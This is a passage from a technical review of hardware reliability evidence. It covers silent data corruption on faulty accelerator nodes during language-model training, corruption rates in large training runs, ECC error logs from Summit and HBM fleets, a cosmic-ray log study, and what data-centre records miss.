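The best evidence on accelerators comes from Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 nodes (servers with several accelerators each) that had failed its tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy node and trained the same language model on both at once. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, so any two healthy nodes gave results identical to the last bit. Any difference within a pair therefore came from a defect in the failed node.

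Three experiments measured the errors at different levels. The first compared the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block (the two main parts of a layer) on a healthy and a faulty node, and replaced the faulty values with the healthy ones before the next block could use them. The second let errors spread within a training step, compared the gradients, and then copied the healthy node's weights to the faulty one. The third made no corrections.

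The nodes differed enormously. These are the results for six of them:

| Node | Wrong values in attention outputs | Relative error of wrong values, at worst | Gradient error, worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 318 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 209 | 1,120 | 1.0% |
| 9 | 1 in 91,000 | 119 | 1.7% |
| 7 | 1 in 470,000 | 43 | 0.8% |
| 14 | 1 in 15 billion | 1.1 | 3.7% |
| 13 | None | – | 0.4% |

The middle columns cover the forward pass only. A relative error of 318 means that the wrong values in one block differed from the correct ones by an average of 318 times the correct value. In the backward pass, Node 9's relative error reached almost 10¹³. Some caution is warranted with such large values, because even a small error is enormous relative to a correct value close to 0.

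Three of the 15 nodes produced no errors in the first experiment. Among the other 12, the most error-prone node had about four trillion times as many wrong values as the least error-prone, so no single activation rate of the kind used in *LLM-PRISM* could represent them all.

The difference between the faulty and correct gradients never exceeded 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient, and for 12 of the 15 nodes it stayed below 2%. Some of the faults that Altenbernd and colleagues simulated had larger effects, causing NaNs or sudden jumps in the overall size of the gradient.

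Node 14 rarely produced a wrong value in the first experiment, but its gradients were wrong at every step in the second. The constant comparisons used to detect errors in the first experiment slowed the accelerators. Ma and colleagues think this lighter load made errors less frequent, an effect that load would not have on a stuck bit.

When nothing corrected the errors, the training loss on every faulty node was practically the same as on its healthy partner, but their weights slowly drifted apart. Node 13 made no error until step 450, and then its weights began to drift quickly too. Most nodes drifted at a similar pace, even though some made errors far more often than others. One small error seems to be enough to start the drift, and training itself then increases it.

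Drift alone doesn't prove damage, so the researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions and examined the finished models. For comparison, they trained it on a healthy node with the examples in a different order, which changed 6.7% of its answers on a reading test. Most of the defects changed no more answers than the reordering did, and accuracy was about the same.

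Node 6 was the exception. Its loss jumped near the end of training on the reading test, and the finished model got every question wrong, while the model trained on the healthy node got 90.79% right. Random guessing would have done better, so the Node 6 model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. Loss also jumped on other faulty nodes, but earlier in training, and those models recovered.

Fifteen nodes are too few to estimate how often a defect ruins a model. The provider's tests included a short language-model training run, so the sample probably over-represents defects that affect such training. Each model also trained entirely on one faulty node, whereas in a large cluster, averaging with healthy nodes would dilute most of the errors.

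### Silent corruption in large training runs

Ma and colleagues also cite figures from two very large training runs. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every nine days. Google estimated that a silent corruption event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that the Llama 3 run used 16,384 H100 graphics processors and had 419 unexpected interruptions in that period, so silent corruption accounted for 1.4% of them.

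At the rate in Google's fleet data, 1,000 defective chips per million, a cluster the size of the Llama cluster would have about 16 defective chips. At the median error rate, those chips would together produce about 19 wrong outputs in 54 days. The six interruptions in the Llama count are plausible if most wrong outputs do no visible harm. The agreement is only rough, because the chips are different and Meta may have removed some defective ones beforehand.

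The problem has continued with newer hardware. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta began training on AMD's MI350X processors. It lists silent corruption among the new kinds of failure that appeared at scale, along with faults in HBM and in memory access between parts of the processor. As Meta resolved these problems, the rate of training failures fell to less than half its peak.

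### Double-bit errors on the Summit supercomputer

Memory with ECC records many of its own errors. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) analyses the logs of Summit, a supercomputer with about 27,700 graphics processors. It deals mainly with double-bit errors, which ECC detects but can't correct, and each of which stops the program.

Between January 2020 and May 2022, the Summit supercomputer had 295 double-bit errors, about one every three days, on only 112 processors. If each error had struck a processor at random, as the bit-flip model assumes, about 293 different processors would have been hit. One processor had about 31 of the errors. On processors with repeated errors, the median time between errors was 20 hours.

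Some of this repetition occurs because the software can take a faulty block of memory out of use only after a restart, and only up to 64 blocks. Until the restart, programs can use the same bad cells again. Oles and colleagues also suspect that manufacturing differences make some processors more prone to errors. When they counted only errors at least five days after the previous one on the same processor, 166 remained. At least 54 of these were therefore repeats after five days or more.

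The errors tended to follow large swings in power use but were not significantly linked to high temperature. The swings were clearest over the 15 minutes before an error. Oles and colleagues infer from this that minutes can pass between the corruption and its discovery, since ECC detects a wrong bit only when the data is read. Scientific programs may leave data unread for that long, but a language model in use reads its weights many times a second, so the error would be found almost at once.

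### Cells, rows and columns in high-bandwidth memory

A larger study, *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), reports where errors occurred in more than 60,000 HBM2 chips, using logs collected from 19 data centres over two years. The logs contain 466 million corrected errors from only 10,817 cells, an average of about 43,000 per cell. Every read of a faulty cell can add another entry, so the number of errors is a poor measure of the number of faults.

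The memory in each chip consists of banks, which are grids of rows and columns. Wu and colleagues sorted the 1,430 banks with errors by their pattern:

| Pattern of errors in the bank | Share of faulty banks |
|---|---|
| One cell | 50.0% |
| Two separate cells | 4.7% |
| One or two columns, or mostly in certain columns | 29.2% |
| One or two rows, or mostly in certain rows | 5.0% |
| Irregular | 11.1% |

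Half of the faults affected more than one cell. In nearly half of the banks whose only errors were uncorrectable ones that needed immediate action, all the errors were in one cell. ECC would have corrected a single wrong bit, so a "cell" in these logs must be an address that holds several bits. The faults in the first row of the table may therefore also involve more than one bit.

Earlier studies of ordinary DRAM found more faulty rows than columns. Wu and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the vertical connections between the stacked layers of HBM, because a broken connection can look like a faulty column. In a neural network, such a fault could put errors at regular intervals through a weight tensor, a pattern that neither a single bit flip nor randomly scattered flips would reproduce.

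When a bank had more than one uncorrectable error, the next came within an hour in 83.3% of cases. On the day before a corrected error, 61% of the accelerators averaged more than 40 °C, while before an uncorrectable error most were between 30 and 40 °C. Without the same figures for healthy accelerators, these don't prove that heat caused the errors, and on Summit it seems not to have mattered much.

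### Looking for cosmic rays in the logs

*DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues, 2024) reports no sign that cosmic rays influenced memory errors on two computers in Barcelona. The study compared the computers' error logs with readings from a neutron detector elsewhere in Spain, since the number of errors might rise and fall with the number of particles if particles from space caused many of them. The larger computer, MareNostrum 3, had more than 25,000 memory modules and recorded 4.5 million corrected and 71 uncorrected errors in about two years. The other was a prototype without ECC.

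This doesn't rule out particle strikes. The neutron count varied only moderately during the study, so even errors caused entirely by neutrons would have varied little. Both computers were also close to sea level, where there are fewer neutrons, and Boixaderas and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis at higher altitudes. The beam tests described earlier show that neutrons can flip bits, but the logs are no reason to assume that neutrons cause most errors in working memory.

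Transient faults can't be identified directly from the logs. Boixaderas and colleagues call an error transient if it occurred only once in its cell and no other error occurred in the same row or column. This rule would include a weak cell that happened to fail once, and would exclude a particle strike if the computer read the flipped bit twice before correcting it in memory.

### What the records leave out

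Data centre records do not include undetected errors. Google found 10% of the defective machines on one platform only because engineers had built checks into important software, and most programs have no such checks. Ma and colleagues added checksums to the matrix multiplications on their faulty nodes, but the checksums did not detect the errors reliably.

ECC logs can be wrong or incomplete. As explained earlier, the usual code often treats three wrong bits as a single-bit error and changes a fourth bit. The log would then list a corrected error, although the program had received a wrong value. On MareNostrum 3, the software recorded the location of at most one error every tenth of a second, however many occurred. In one of the two logs that Wu and colleagues used, new entries could overwrite old ones.

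The physical cause usually remains unknown. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the vendors for analysis, and it chooses those that look most informative, so the results don't describe defective chips in general:

| Result of the vendor's analysis | Share of returned chips |
|---|---|
| The vendor could not reproduce a fault | 36% |
| The chip failed tests that it had passed when new | 29% |
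| The vendor found a gap in its tests and closed it | 18% |
| The vendor knew of a gap but could not close it | 10% |
| The chip suffered damage on the way | 7% |

The chips in the 29% probably developed their faults in use, which matters for any comparison with factory tests. Mitra and colleagues say that engineers have fault models for soft errors in flip-flops that agree with hardware tests, but no equally accurate models for manufacturing defects. They call stuck-at faults "grossly inaccurate", but they cite the Stanford experiments for this, so the remark isn't independent evidence.

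Operators also remove faulty hardware before anyone can study it for long. Administrators of MareNostrum 3 retired 51 memory modules at the first signs of trouble. The nodes that Ma and colleagues borrowed were later repaired and returned to service. Recent NVIDIA processors automatically stop using faulty blocks of memory.

The share of defects that operators find before deployment depends partly on which tests they count as "pre-production". Alibaba found 90% of its faulty processors in such tests, whereas Google found only 12% of the defective machines on one platform before deployment. But Alibaba's figure includes tests on machines that it had already deployed and then reinstalled, and without those tests it falls to 27%.

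The chips that reach researchers are a selected group. Vavelidou and colleagues drew their 100 defective servers from more than 3,000 that Google had already set aside, often because they had failed other tests. Many of those tests concentrate on arithmetic, so arithmetic defects are probably over-represented. Even a confirmed defect can be hard to reproduce. The researchers reserved 20 servers that had each failed at least one earlier test, and six produced no errors in any of the experiments.
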